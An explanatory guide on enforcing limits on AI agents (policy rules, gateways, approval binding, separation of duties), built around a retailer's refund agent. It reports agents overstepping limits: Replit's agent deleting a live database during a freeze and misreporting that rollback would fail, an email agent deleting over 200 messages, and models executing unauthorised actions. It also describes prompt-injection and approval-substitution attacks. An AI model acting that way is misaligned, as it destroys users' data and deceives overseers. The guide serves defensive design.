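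A rule can also pass every structural check and still reverse the policy's meaning. A telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model wrote a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time the agent should make them. Yu and colleagues detected the error by replaying conversations in which an agent had completed its task without enforced rules. The ban would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests. The same condition refused none of 44 calls when applied to the tool that restores a phone line, so they could keep that part of the rule.

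Help Net Security reports that Greenlight offers a similar check, which shows teams which recorded calls a proposed rule would block before they accept it. Teams can test the rule only against calls in the recordings, so they would find the mistake in the $500 rule only if those calls included a refund of exactly $500.

Enforcing the surviving rules cut the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. If the airline's policy is read as letting one "yes" from the customer cover a whole batch of changes, its starting figure is 36.8%. The agent ran on a small open model, and a stronger one would probably break fewer rules even without enforcement. Enforcement did not noticeably hurt the agent's success rate on a single attempt, which rose from 39.2% to 47.6% on airline tasks and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% on retail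 tasks. Neither change was statistically significant.

The violations that got through matter more for the refund agent. Of the 40 in the retail test, 21 fell under two clauses for which the system had produced no rule. One of them restricts which card or account may receive a refund. Another 14 violated the confirmation clause and got through mostly because the rule did not cover the tool for changing a customer's address.

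Structural checks and replay cannot find a missing rule, because both start from the rules that exist. To find missing rules, the retailer should go through its returns policy sentence by sentence, writing beside each one the rule that enforces it or a note that none does. The violation rates are similarly incomplete, because they cover only the 16 airline and 11 retail clauses that Yu and colleagues encoded by hand for the comparison.

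### Words that need judgment

Some policy sentences will have no matching rule because they depend on judgment, such as those that use the word "unusual". Amounts, recipients, dates and counts translate exactly into rules, provided the engine can see the data.

| Sentence in the returns policy | What a rule can test | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds above $500 need approval | The amount in the call | Several smaller refunds |
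| Refund only the card used for the purchase | Whether the card matches the order record | A customer who has closed that card |
| Give refunds for 90 days after the order | The date in the order record | A parcel that arrived two months late |
| Refer unusual requests to a supervisor | Whether this is the customer's third refund in 24 hours | A first request with an implausible story |
| Refund damaged goods | A "damaged" field that an employee or a model fills in | A wrong entry in that field |

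The simplest way to fix a vague limit is to replace the vague word with a number. For example, AWS suggests limiting transfers to less than $10,000 instead of a "reasonable" amount. The new rule is easy to test, but it would allow a $9,000 payment to a supplier who is owed $90.

Exact rules can also block actions that any employee would allow. Yu and colleagues tested a rule that let a banking agent pay only accounts that the user had named or had paid before. Simulated attackers reached their goal in 46.5% of test runs without the rules and in none with them. But the agent could no longer pay a genuine bill when the account number appeared only on the bill, and the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%.

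When a limit can't be expressed as a number, a model can read the text and reduce it to one of a few fixed values, which an exact rule then tests. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built this way. Software computes some facts directly, such as whether the task allows a given tool. A model supplies others, such as whether a parameter came from an untrusted source, but it can answer only with values from a set list and does not decide whether the call goes ahead.

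A model also drafts ActGov's rules. A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, then looks for any case that the rules allow but a stated safety requirement forbids. Administrators confirm the rules once it finds none. The solver's guarantee covers only the stated requirements and holds only if the values are correct.

AWS sells a version of the same idea. According to AWS, AgentCore rules have been able to call Bedrock Guardrails, a service that checks text for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive data, since June 2026. In one of AWS's examples, a rule allows a transfer only if Guardrails finds no account numbers in the accompanying text.

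In all these designs, hostile text can still distort the value the model supplies. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user's original request is trustworthy and that attacks arrive through other content. That assumption suits an employee's assistant better than a refund agent, whose user may make a false claim.

As with the approval tiers, the retailer can let a model's output tighten a limit but never loosen one. For example, a model could label each customer's story as consistent, inconsistent or unclear, and a forbid rule could block the refund if the label is inconsistent or unclear until a supervisor approves it.

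## Placing the check where every action passes it

Even a correct rule limits only the calls that reach it. The retailer can put its $500 limit in the model's instructions, in the agent's program (the software that runs the model's tool calls), in a gateway in front of the tools, or in the payment system.

| Where the limit sits | What it can take into account | What it misses | Who can change it |
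|---|---|---|---|
| Model's instructions | The whole conversation, including the customer's story | Any refund the model proposes despite the instruction | The builder, and in effect anyone whose text outweighs the rule |
| Agent's own program | The tool, its parameters and the session | Actions that start outside the program's tool-calling step | The agent's developers |
| Gateway | The content of each request and the caller's identity | Requests that take another route | The gateway's administrators |
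| Payment system's permissions | Every request made with a given key, from any program | The conversation and the reason for the refund | The payment account's administrators, within the provider's options |

AWS accepts that a limit in the agent's or the tool's code is more robust than an instruction, but warns that such checks become hard to audit once they are scattered across many tools. It recommends a single checkpoint outside both the agent and the tools. If the retailer added a second agent for phone orders, a $500 check in the first agent's code would not apply to the second until somebody copied it. A gateway applies one rule to both agents, and a limit on the payment account can apply to employees as well.

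The last column matters because the person who builds an agent also wants it to finish its work. A builder who finds the $500 limit inconvenient can delete it from the system prompt in seconds, but if the limit is set in a gateway that another team runs, the builder has to ask that team to change it.

A gateway can also act before the model proposes anything. AgentCore's gateway leaves a tool off the list it sends to the agent if the rules would block every call to that tool. A model is much less likely to propose an operation it has no description of.

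### Limits that existed only as instructions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit. The project was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025), drawing on Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually.

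Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of the development database from the live one, better rollback, and a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without the agent making them. According to Tom's Hardware, Masad said the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically". Unlike the freeze, the separation restricts which database the agent's work can reach, so it holds even if the model doesn't follow what a user has typed.

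The only restraint on Summer Yue's email agent, which ran on a framework called OpenClaw, was also a sentence in a chat, and TechBriefly (2026) reported that the agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue first tried to stop it with chat messages. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which Yue asks what is going on while the agent runs commands to delete mail in bulk. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent stopped only when Yue killed its processes on the computer. The agent only had to make suggestions, so a mailbox login that allowed reading but not deleting would have been enough.

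Neither case says how often agents break such rules, because people rarely post about the sessions in which an agent waits as told.

### What a gateway can guarantee

AWS promises enforcement only for tool traffic that passes through its gateway. If the agent's program also holds its own key to the payment system, a request made with that key bypasses the gateway, so the policy engine never evaluates it and the gateway's log does not record it.

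Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, set out the conditions for a guarantee more exactly. Their system, FORGE, is a monitor outside the model that checks each action against a policy before the action runs. They guarantee that a forbidden action never executes if two conditions hold:

- **Complete mediation:** the monitor intercepts every action that the policy covers before the action has any outside effect.
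- **Faithful observation:** the facts that the monitor passes to the policy correctly describe the action, the people involved and the events that led up to it.

FORGE can meet the first condition only for software to which Palumbo and colleagues have added interception code, including several agent frameworks and two common web request libraries. They make no guarantees about actions sent through other channels. Because of the second condition, the retailer takes the order date from the order record, not from the model.

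PocketOS lacked complete mediation. The agent's token worked directly at the hosting provider, Railway, so a gateway in front of the agent's approved tools could not have blocked the deletion. According to the AI Incident Database, Railway later helped recover the data and patched its safeguards.

The retailer can come close to complete mediation by making the gateway the only holder of the payment key. If the agent's program sends a request that skips the gateway, the payment system rejects it because it lacks the key. FORGE supports a similar arrangement, in which the monitor adds the credential to a web request so the agent never has to hold it.

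The retailer should also request a key that can only issue refunds, with a maximum refund amount if the provider offers one. The maximum has to be high enough for the large refunds that a supervisor approves. A $5,000 maximum, for example, would limit the loss from a single refund if somebody misconfigured the gateway, but the retailer would still need the $500 rule.

### Measuring coverage

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured how much of an agent's activity each placement covers. They listed 15 action paths, or routes by which a model's decision can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool server, a program the agent starts, or a task it hands to another agent. They compared eight designs, from no control to a check in the operating system's kernel, the core software that handles a computer's file and network operations. For each path and design, they worked out whether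 the action would reach the check.

| Where the check sits | Paths it covers, out of 15 | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tool servers only | 1 | The content of each request |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network connections blocked | 3, plus 1 that the block stops | The content of each request |
| Agent's own program | 5 | The tool's parameters and, in some designs, its name and the session |
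| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File paths and network addresses, but not the tool or the session |

These counts leave out a few paths where coverage depends on how a company has connected its systems. Even together, checks in the gateways and in the agent's own program miss five paths. A check in the kernel covers nearly every path but is of little use for enforcing a refund limit, because a record of a network connection does not contain the amount. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining a check in the agent's program with monitoring in the kernel.

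They then tested the designs on real software. Their framework replayed 15 fixed actions without a language model, so the actions were the same in every run. A sensor in the kernel recorded what happened on the machine, and the framework compared that record with the control's log. It classed an action as "checked" if the control had evaluated it, "bypassed" if it took effect without evaluation, and "prevented" if something other than the policy, such as a network filter, had stopped it. Each run began only after the control had refused a test action, because actions missed by a control that was still starting up would look like a gap in coverage.

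One design combined the gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit with permission checks in the agent's program, and it evaluated all seven tool calls. In every run, the other eight actions, which included writing files and starting programs, took effect without evaluation. ActPlane, a control that works in the kernel, evaluated seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls. A kernel control covers only the operations that its developers have connected it to, so it may check far fewer operations than its position in the kernel allows.

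The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the coverage table is based on reasoning. Toyoda and colleagues drew up the list of paths in discussion with two AI models, and nothing proves that it is complete. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the check decides correctly. A gateway whose rule mistakenly allowed $50,000 refunds would still receive a full coverage score for every refund call it evaluated.

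Coding agents such as those at PocketOS and Replit need many of these paths to do their work. The refund agent has only three tools. If the retailer gives it no way to run commands or write files, most of the uncovered paths disappear. For an agent this simple, removing unneeded abilities is probably easier than monitoring them.

### Telling an agent and stopping it

Three groups have compared agents that only had written rules with agents whose rules were also enforced.

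FORGE records messages, tool calls and results, and links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Before an action runs, FORGE checks the action and its history against rules written in Datalog, a logic programming language. If the rules forbid the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

Palumbo and colleagues asked a GPT-4.1-mini agent to summarise a document and email the summary, but the document contained hidden instructions to send secret files to an outsider. The agent sent the files in all five trials when a prompt forbade leaking data, and in none under each of three enforced configurations. Under enforcement, it still completed an ordinary email task every time. In a second experiment, agents researching drug side effects had to get a supervisor agent's approval before querying a government database. They made 40 unauthorised queries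 in 15 trials without enforcement and none with it, and gave the right answer in every trial either way. Both experiments are small, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

The rule check is unlikely to be too slow to use. On customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, which Yu and colleagues also used, FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond. Airline tasks took an average of 70.7 seconds with enforcement and 67.1 without, retail tasks took about the same time either way, and model costs rose by less than 4%. Delays grow when the monitor refuses often, because the agent has to call the model again after each refusal. The drug research took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4, and its cost rose from 5.9 to 7.1 cents per trial.

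Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, used much simpler checks on the same airline tasks. The airline's tools accept any well-formed request, even one that the written policy forbids. When a GPT-4o-mini agent failed a task, 78% of the failures left wrong records behind without any error message. Reddy and colleagues added four gates, short pieces of ordinary code that read the booking database and the proposed call and then allow or reject it:

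- one blocks cancellations that the fare, timing or insurance rules do not permit;
- one blocks baggage changes that misprice free bags or wrongly remove bags;
- one blocks changes to the number of passengers;
- one blocks changes to any record that the agent has not read first.

The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many trials gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent got right in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. This measure matters more to a company that needs identical requests to be handled the same way each time.

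In one task, which is close to the retailer's problem, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16. The cancellation gate checked the booking record, so the customer's story had no effect on its decision.

The gates varied in accuracy. In an audit of a slightly larger set, the cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly, and accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of them legitimate. Reddy and colleagues also designed the gates to let a call through if the gate's own code crashed. That avoids false refusals in an experiment, but a retailer's refund check should refuse the call if its code crashes.

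In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of enforcement by giving agents the same policy with and without a check that enforced it. They work for Skilder, which sells the system they tested, and they ran it against a simulated authorisation layer. In their scenario, a business customer wants a refund after a service outage. Under the policy, the agent must open a ticket, offer a 30-day extension, then offer a 50% credit, and issue the refund only if the customer declines both offers. In each condition, six models ran the scenario five times each, for a total of 30 runs.

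Agents paid too early in nine runs when they had only guidance and could use every tool from the start. They did so in five runs when Skilder supplied the policy and tools for their assigned role, still as guidance. Dividing the work among specialist agents led to 18 early payments. Stettler and colleagues then added a guard that refused the refund until the agent had completed the earlier steps. With the guard, no early payment went through, either with every tool available or with Skilder's roles.

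In another scenario, similar to the camera refund, a customer demands $1,200 and the support role may refund at most $500. With Skilder's limit in place, no refund above $500 went through in 60 runs, but the model attempted a larger refund in only one of them. In nine other runs, the model paid out $500, which the limit allowed but the customer had not agreed to accept. The retailer's rule has the same gap, because an agent that cannot refund $2,000 for the camera might refund $500 instead of asking a supervisor. A second rule could close this gap by blocking any refund smaller than the price of the returned item unless the customer's acceptance is on record.

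### When enforcement raises task success

The same experiments give mixed evidence on a common objection to enforcement, that an agent will finish less of its work if its actions keep being refused.

| Experiment | Tasks completed without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Palumbo and colleagues, airline, three models | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Palumbo and colleagues, retail, three models | 86.3% | 87.4% |
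| Palumbo and colleagues, ordinary tasks from AgentDojo | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Reddy and colleagues, airline, GPT-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues, airline, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Reddy and colleagues, eight retail tasks | 62.5% | 57.8% |
| Stettler and colleagues, every tool available | 66.7% | 90.0% |
| Stettler and colleagues, tools by role | 83.3% | 80.0% |

Enforcement helped most where the tools would otherwise have carried out a forbidden change. In the airline system, wrongly cancelling a booking usually makes the task impossible to complete, whereas blocking the cancellation lets the agent try again. FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model. Success on those 33 rose by 31.1 percentage points, which accounts for nearly all of the overall gain. The retail tools already reject many forbidden requests, so a separate check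 adds less. Success on retail tasks fell slightly, which could be chance, though Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a programming error that blocked corrected requests.

A refusal helps only if the agent can find a permitted way forward. In the test with every tool available, Stettler and colleagues' guard blocked a refund in eight runs, and the agent then completed a valid refund in six of them. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. Stronger models may recover more often, but they still need the check. GPT-5.2 proposed calls that the gates rejected in 43 of 250 runs. Its gain in the table, however, comes from one unrepeated experiment with a wide margin of error.

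The largest loss came on AgentDojo, a public test that hides hostile instructions in tool results to redirect an agent. Palumbo and colleagues' rules checked whether the user had requested an action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. They cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but also stopped many legitimate actions. A stricter policy refused any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted content. It cut successful attacks to 0.6%, but ordinary task success fell to 33.2%. An agent that has to read customers' attachments could hardly work under that policy.

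Part of the difference comes from how each test defines success. τ²-bench compares the final records with the correct ones, so a forbidden change counts as a failed task and blocking it can only help the score. AgentDojo scores attacks separately, so blocking one does not by itself raise the task score. If the retailer measures success by closed requests, enforcement will look like a loss whenever it blocks a refund that should not be paid. Counting wrongly paid refunds as failures would give a fairer comparison.

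The agent still needs written instructions. In FORGE's customer-service tests, the agents had the full policy in their prompts both with and without enforcement. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving IBM's CUGA agent five policies raised its success on 26 back-office tasks from 46.2% to 78.2%. Some of that gain came from a guard that turned away questions the agent could not answer, and the rest came from guidance, such as warnings about unreliable services and step-by-step procedures for complicated questions. The retailer should therefore enforce the $500 limit at the gateway and also use the system prompt to state the limit and explain how to request approval for a larger refund.

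## Pausing for a person's confirmation

The gateway blocks the $2,000 camera refund until a supervisor approves it. To get that approval, the retailer's software has to pause the agent mid-task, perhaps for hours, and later resume it with the refund unchanged.

### Suspending and resuming a run

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, describes how a run can stop and restart. For the camera refund, the sequence would be:

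1. The agent proposes a refund call that names the order, the card and an amount of $2,000.
2. The toolkit checks whether the refund tool needs approval. It does, and nobody has decided yet, so the toolkit holds the call and pauses the run.
3. The retailer's software saves the state of the run, including the pending call, in a database.
4. The software shows the supervisor the request.
5. The supervisor answers. The software loads the saved state, adds the answer and restarts the run where it stopped.
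6. If the supervisor approved, the toolkit executes the refund. If not, the model receives a refusal, which the retailer can word itself, and continues without the refund.
7. The software records the decision.

Saving the run lets the retailer shut the program down while waiting for confirmation. A program that keeps running while it waits is more likely to fail. On AgentCore, for example, a session ends after 15 minutes if the waiting code blocks the platform's health checks, according to AWS.

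For the last step, AWS recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the answer, the operation, the decision and any escalation. The retailer should also keep the operation's exact parameters, because a log entry that reads "refund approved" won't settle a dispute over the amount.

If the retailer updates its agent during a long wait for confirmation, the new version may not be able to continue the old run. OpenAI suggests storing a version number with each saved run and keeping the old version of the toolkit available to finish it.

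The refund must also run only once. If the connection fails after the payment system has paid but before the software has recorded the payment, a restarted run could pay again. The usual remedy is to give the refund a unique identifier so that the payment system can detect a repeat. AgentCore guards against a related fault with inline functions, which AWS's *Tools* describes as tools that pause the run and pass the call to the deployer's own code. AgentCore keeps the pending call in the session, and a duplicate, outdated or replayed answer cannot restart the run.

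### Confirming a call or taking it over

Amazon Bedrock Agents, AWS's older agent service, offers two kinds of pause. AWS closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can keep using both kinds. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode* names inline functions as the replacement for the second kind.

AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* describes how an agent can ask a user to confirm an action before it runs. The builder marks the actions that need confirmation. When the agent chooses one of them, the service sends the action's name, its parameters and a unique identifier to the company's application. The application displays them and sends back the user's choice of CONFIRM or DENY. The action runs only after a CONFIRM.

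The second, return of control, passes the whole call to the application, which can let the user edit it before executing it. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* describes an employee with five days of leave who asks for three. The agent checks the balance and returns control, and the employee changes the 3 to 100. The agent checked the old number, so the system that books the leave has to reject the new one. Similarly, if a supervisor tries to lower the camera refund from $2,000 to $1,500 but types $15,000, the retailer's software has to check the edited amount.

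A builder can restrict what an approver may change. In a sample from *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools*, part of the documentation for Google's agent toolkit, a manager can grant fewer days off than an employee requested, but the tool never grants more. LangChain, another toolkit, lets the builder choose which responses an approver can give for each tool. In its example, the approver can only approve or reject calls to a tool that runs database commands.

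Both Bedrock features suit cases where the application's user is also the approver. For the refund agent, that user is the customer. For a separate reviewer, AWS suggests Step Functions, its service for running multi-step processes. The process pauses and issues a token, and a separate approval application returns the token with the reviewer's decision.

### When nobody answers

Creatio's tool confirmation offers a similar choice of approver, with a time limit for each. Under self-confirmation, the person chatting with the agent has five minutes to answer by default, and the builder can set anything from one minute to an hour. Under delegated approval, the default, a designated approver has 60 minutes, adjustable from five minutes to 24 hours. If nobody answers in time, Creatio does not run the tool.

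According to an earlier version of the same page, Creatio passed an unanswered self-confirmation to a delegated approver. A company that planned around that fallback would now have its unconfirmed actions refused.

The time limits have no effect until the builder switches the confirmation policy from "Observe" to "Enforce". A new policy starts in "Observe", which logs calls to the tool but does not stop them.

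Refusing by default protects the retailer's money, but it can leave an honest customer without an answer. With a 60-minute limit, a request made at 11 p.m. lapses at midnight, long before a supervisor arrives. Even the 24-hour maximum doesn't last from Friday evening to Monday morning. AWS recommends passing an overdue request to a second reviewer or a manager before applying a safe default, which is typically to block the action. The retailer could also turn each lapsed request into a task for the next working day and have the agent tell the customer that the claim is still pending.

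### A $200 approval and a $2,000 refund

Suppose the retailer has lowered its limit to $187.50. A customer reports a scratch on a new $2,000 camera and agrees to keep it for a $200 partial refund. A supervisor approves the $200, but the payment system pays out $2,000. This error could happen in at least three ways.

The supervisor may have approved any use of a tool instead of one specific call. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, lists several products that ask for approval tool by tool. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines the difference formally. In its example, Alice approves a reply, but hostile text has led the agent to propose a different message containing private data. If Alice's approval covers the next use of the sending tool, the private data goes out. That message also uses up the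 approval, so the monitor blocks the reply Alice wanted to send. If her approval covers the exact arguments, the hostile call succeeds only if it sends the same reply she approved.

The saved call may also change while it waits. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) examined the approval features of agent toolkits and could measure protection against such changes in eight cases. Three tied the approval firmly to the call's arguments, one did so partly and four failed. OpenAI's toolkit passed because it rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ from the approved ones. Some of the others execute whatever arguments the saved run contains when it restarts.

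An agent may request approval and make the payment in separate calls. AWS's documentation for inline functions includes a sample tool called `approve_purchase`, which takes an item and an amount but doesn't buy anything. If the person approves, the model has to make the purchase with another call, and nothing in the sample ensures that this call uses the approved amount.

The outcome depends on what the approval covers:

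| The approval covers | $2,000 instead of $200 | The same $200 refund a second time |
|---|---|---|
| The refund tool, for the whole session | Runs | Runs |
| The next call to the refund tool | Runs, if it comes first | Refused |
| This exact call, without a limit on use | Refused | Runs |
| This exact call, once | Refused | Refused |

To get the result in the last row, the retailer's software can store each approval with the operation, order, card, amount, an expiry time and a unique number. Immediately before payment, the gateway compares the call with that record and marks the approval as used. A call for $2,000 doesn't match the $200 approval, so the retailer avoids overpaying by $1,800.

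The mark showing that an approval has been used has to be stored outside the saved run. *Approve What, Exactly?* found five cases in which restoring an older copy of the run let the action execute twice on the same approval, because the approval had no unique number or expiry of its own.

A timeout limits how long a request can wait for an answer, while an expiry time limits how long the answer stays valid. An approval needs to expire because the facts behind it can change. For example, while the approved $200 refund is waiting to run, an employee might refund the same order by phone. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reviews 17 security flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover the action that ran. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after the facts it depended on had changed.

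An approval can often expire after a few minutes, because the software can restart a run as soon as the supervisor answers. But someone could still refund the order by phone within those minutes. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes checking, at the moment of execution, that the approval is still live, that the facts behind it are still true and that it covers the exact action. A deployer can't leave this check to the agent, because all five models that Santos-Grueiro tested mostly went ahead with unauthorised actions when nothing alerted them to a change, even when they could have looked it up.

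### Dynamic linking in EU payment law

Banks face the same problem when a customer approves one online payment and a fraudster tries to substitute another. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires dynamic linking to address this. When a customer makes an online payment that requires a full identity check, the bank must tell the customer the amount and the payee, and the check produces a code specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code. The bank may accept each code only once and must protect the displayed details from tampering.

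The regulation covers customers' payments, not a retailer's internal approvals, but the retailer can copy its design. It can tie each approval to the refund amount and the customer's card, as the regulation ties each code to an amount and a payee. The retailer should also tie the approval to the order number, because a customer may have two orders on the same card.

Requiring the final amount to match the agreed one exactly is awkward when the final amount isn't known in advance, as when a shop weighs groceries after the customer has paid for them. The European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking*, an answer to a question from the banking industry, allows such a card payment if the final amount is no higher than the agreed one. If it is higher, the bank must repeat the identity check for the new amount or decline the payment. When the exact amount is known in advance, the final amount must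 match it.

Either version would block a $2,000 refund if the supervisor had approved $200, but only the rule for unknown amounts would allow a $150 refund. The retailer could use that rule when the warehouse has not yet inspected an item, with the supervisor approving "up to $200". The refund amount should then come from the inspection record, because the agent could otherwise pay the customer less than the inspection justified.

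The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament is due to vote around 14 December 2026 on a replacement for the underlying payments law, but that most of the new provisions would not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

### Approving more than one call

Approving each call separately takes time, and too many requests cause approval fatigue. Most products therefore let one answer cover several actions, which removes some of the protection that exact matching provides.

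Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, has a setting that lets a person approve all later calls to a tool in the same session by answering "trust" instead of "yes". In the toolkit's example, a user asks the agent to delete the log files in a temporary folder and answers "trust" to the first request. That approval isn't limited to the temporary folder, so the agent could delete files elsewhere without asking. The setting is off by default, and a builder can exclude named tools from it. OpenAI's toolkit offers a similar "always approve" choice for the rest of a run. It saves the choice with the run, so an approval given on Monday still applies if the software resumes that run on Tuesday.

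A supervisor might approve a batch of refunds, such as the day's 20 large ones, with one click. EU law ties the approval of a batch of payments to its total and its payees. The European Banking Authority's *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* adds that the authentication code must be linked to every payee, and that adding, changing or removing an account number invalidates the code. But a link to the total doesn't by itself fix what each payee receives. Swapping one customer's $200 refund with another's $2,000 refund changes neither the total nor the list of customers. The retailer should tie a batch approval to each individual amount, and let the supervisor refuse one refund without refusing the rest. OpenAI's toolkit supports such separate decisions, because a person can settle some pending requests and leave others waiting.

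**As a standing approval.** AWS's security guidance, which lets a reviewer approve routine patterns in advance, calls such an approval a persistent trust grant and sets these conditions:

- The grant covers a specific command, a specific shape of parameters or a specific resource.
- Higher-risk operations are either ineligible or need fresh confirmation at set intervals.
- The company can audit each grant and revoke it.
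- Nobody issues a wildcard grant, which approves every future operation of one type whatever its parameters.

Suppose the retailer recalls a $249 tripod. A supervisor could give the agent a 30-day approval to refund exactly $249 to the original card for any order containing that tripod. An approval for "all refunds for damaged goods" would in practice cover any refund, because any customer can claim damage.

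AWS doesn't mention a limit on the total, but EU payment law has one that the retailer could copy. A bank may skip the full identity check for online payments of up to €30 if the customer's payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The law also allows exemptions for recurring payments of the same amount to the same payee, and for payees on a trusted list, but the customer has to pass the full check to set up either. For the tripod, the retailer could require a new approval after every $5,000 of refunds, which would expose a wrongly described recall after about 20 payments.

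A standing approval works like a new permit rule in the policy engine. It should therefore be kept with the other rules in the gateway, where their administrators can see it, rather than in one supervisor's account settings.

### When no user is present

When a returns form starts the refund agent overnight, nobody is in the chat to press "confirm". A step that needs confirmation then fails, waits in a queue or runs without it, depending on the product and its settings.

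The first outcome occurs in Workato, an automation platform that calls its agents "genies" and their tools "skills". A builder can require user confirmation for a skill, but Workato's *User confirmation* warns that the step won't run if an automated process assigns the task to the genie, because there is no user to approve it. Workato suggests building two skills, one with user confirmation for conversations and one for automated runs with a different approval mechanism. This could be Workato's business approvals, which go to a manager or another designated person. The builder then has a second skill to configure, and if they forget to add the approval to it, the automated agent can act without any confirmation.

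A queue suits the overnight refund better. Creatio's delegated approval and AWS's Step Functions send the request to someone outside the conversation, and Google's toolkit can route it to email or a chat application. A queued request is usable only as long as the paused run remains in storage. Google labels its confirmation feature experimental and says it doesn't work with two of the toolkit's services for storing sessions, one of which uses a database. A builder who needs requests to last until morning should restart the program during a test and check that the pending request is still there.

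HubSpot's Breeze agents can run without confirmation. For a refund agent, this is the most dangerous outcome because the run looks successful. If a step fails instead, the unpaid customer will complain.

### What the prompt has to show

Workato's confirmation step shows the action and the values that the agent has filled in, so that the user can catch values that are plausible but wrong. If a user mentions two support tickets, for example, the agent may update the wrong one. If an employee asks for leave "starting Monday", it may invent an end date. Users can spot these errors only if they recognise the values, so Workato advises builders to check that the prompt shows readable values instead of internal codes. Builders have to check this in a real conversation because the platform's test mode does not reproduce the confirmation step.

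A supervisor who was not in the conversation needs more. AWS warns that review becomes a formality if the reviewer sees only the proposed action, and recommends including the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences, with the main factors highlighted. For the original camera claim, the request might read:

```
Refund $2,000.00 to the card used for the purchase (ending 4417)
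Order: one camera, $2,000.00, bought 21 days ago
Earlier refunds on this order: none
Return: the warehouse has not received the parcel
Customer's claim (unverified): the camera arrived broken
If approved: the money leaves at once and is hard to recover
This request expires at 15:30
```

The fourth line is the most likely to change the supervisor's decision. It does not appear in the refund call, so the software has to get it from the warehouse's records.

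Ordinary software should fill in these lines from the held call and the company's records, because a hostile receipt could distort a summary written by the model. *Approve What, Exactly?* gives only partial credit when the display's reliability depends on the developer building it from structured data. The agent's explanation can appear below the facts, labeled as the agent's.

Custom confirmation messages can also leave out details of what the person is approving. Creatio lets a builder replace the standard self-confirmation message with up to 1,000 characters and offers placeholders for a short or full description of the changes. If the builder writes "The agent needs your approval to continue" without a placeholder, the prompt may not include an amount.

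A confirmation prompt also doesn't guarantee that the action is allowed. Agentforce Coworker, a Salesforce assistant that can create or update up to 15 customer records in one command, acts with the user's permissions. But according to Salesforce's *Give Users Access to Create and Update Records with Agentforce Coworker*, it checks those permissions only after the user confirms, and the update fails if they are insufficient. The late check still prevents the forbidden change, but it wastes the user's time, and someone who closes the window after clicking "confirm" may believe that the records are up to date. The retailer should run its policy check before it asks the supervisor, and again just before payment in case something has changed.

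## Separating the one who proposes from the one who approves

The supervisor's approval now covers one exact refund to one card and can be used only once. It protects the retailer only if the supervisor is independent of whoever asked for the refund, which is harder to establish when an agent is involved. Banks use maker-checker to address the same problem between two employees.

### What the bank rule protects against

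A maker-checker system keeps the two roles apart and records who created each payment, who approved it and when, according to *How Bulk Payments and Maker-Checker Improve Financial Control*, a guide from the Indian bank Kotak.

The rule protects against both mistakes and fraud. A second person may notice that a clerk typed $20,000 instead of $2,000, and a clerk who tries to fraudulently pay a friend now needs a colleague's help. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* justifies the rule on the grounds that two or more people are much less likely to collude than one person is to misbehave alone. The rule does little against a forged invoice that deceives both employees.

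Besides dual authorization, the US government's security catalogue, NIST SP 800-53, includes a broader control called separation of duties. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces this control, which divides functions among different people or roles and keeps staff who administer access rights from also administering audit functions. At the retailer, whoever can change the $500 rule should therefore not be able to edit the refund log.

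The text on dual authorization at myctrl.tools suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and considering the risk of waiting for a second person when public safety requires an immediate response. The retailer's emergencies are smaller, but one employee should still be able to stop the agent, even if restarting it takes two.

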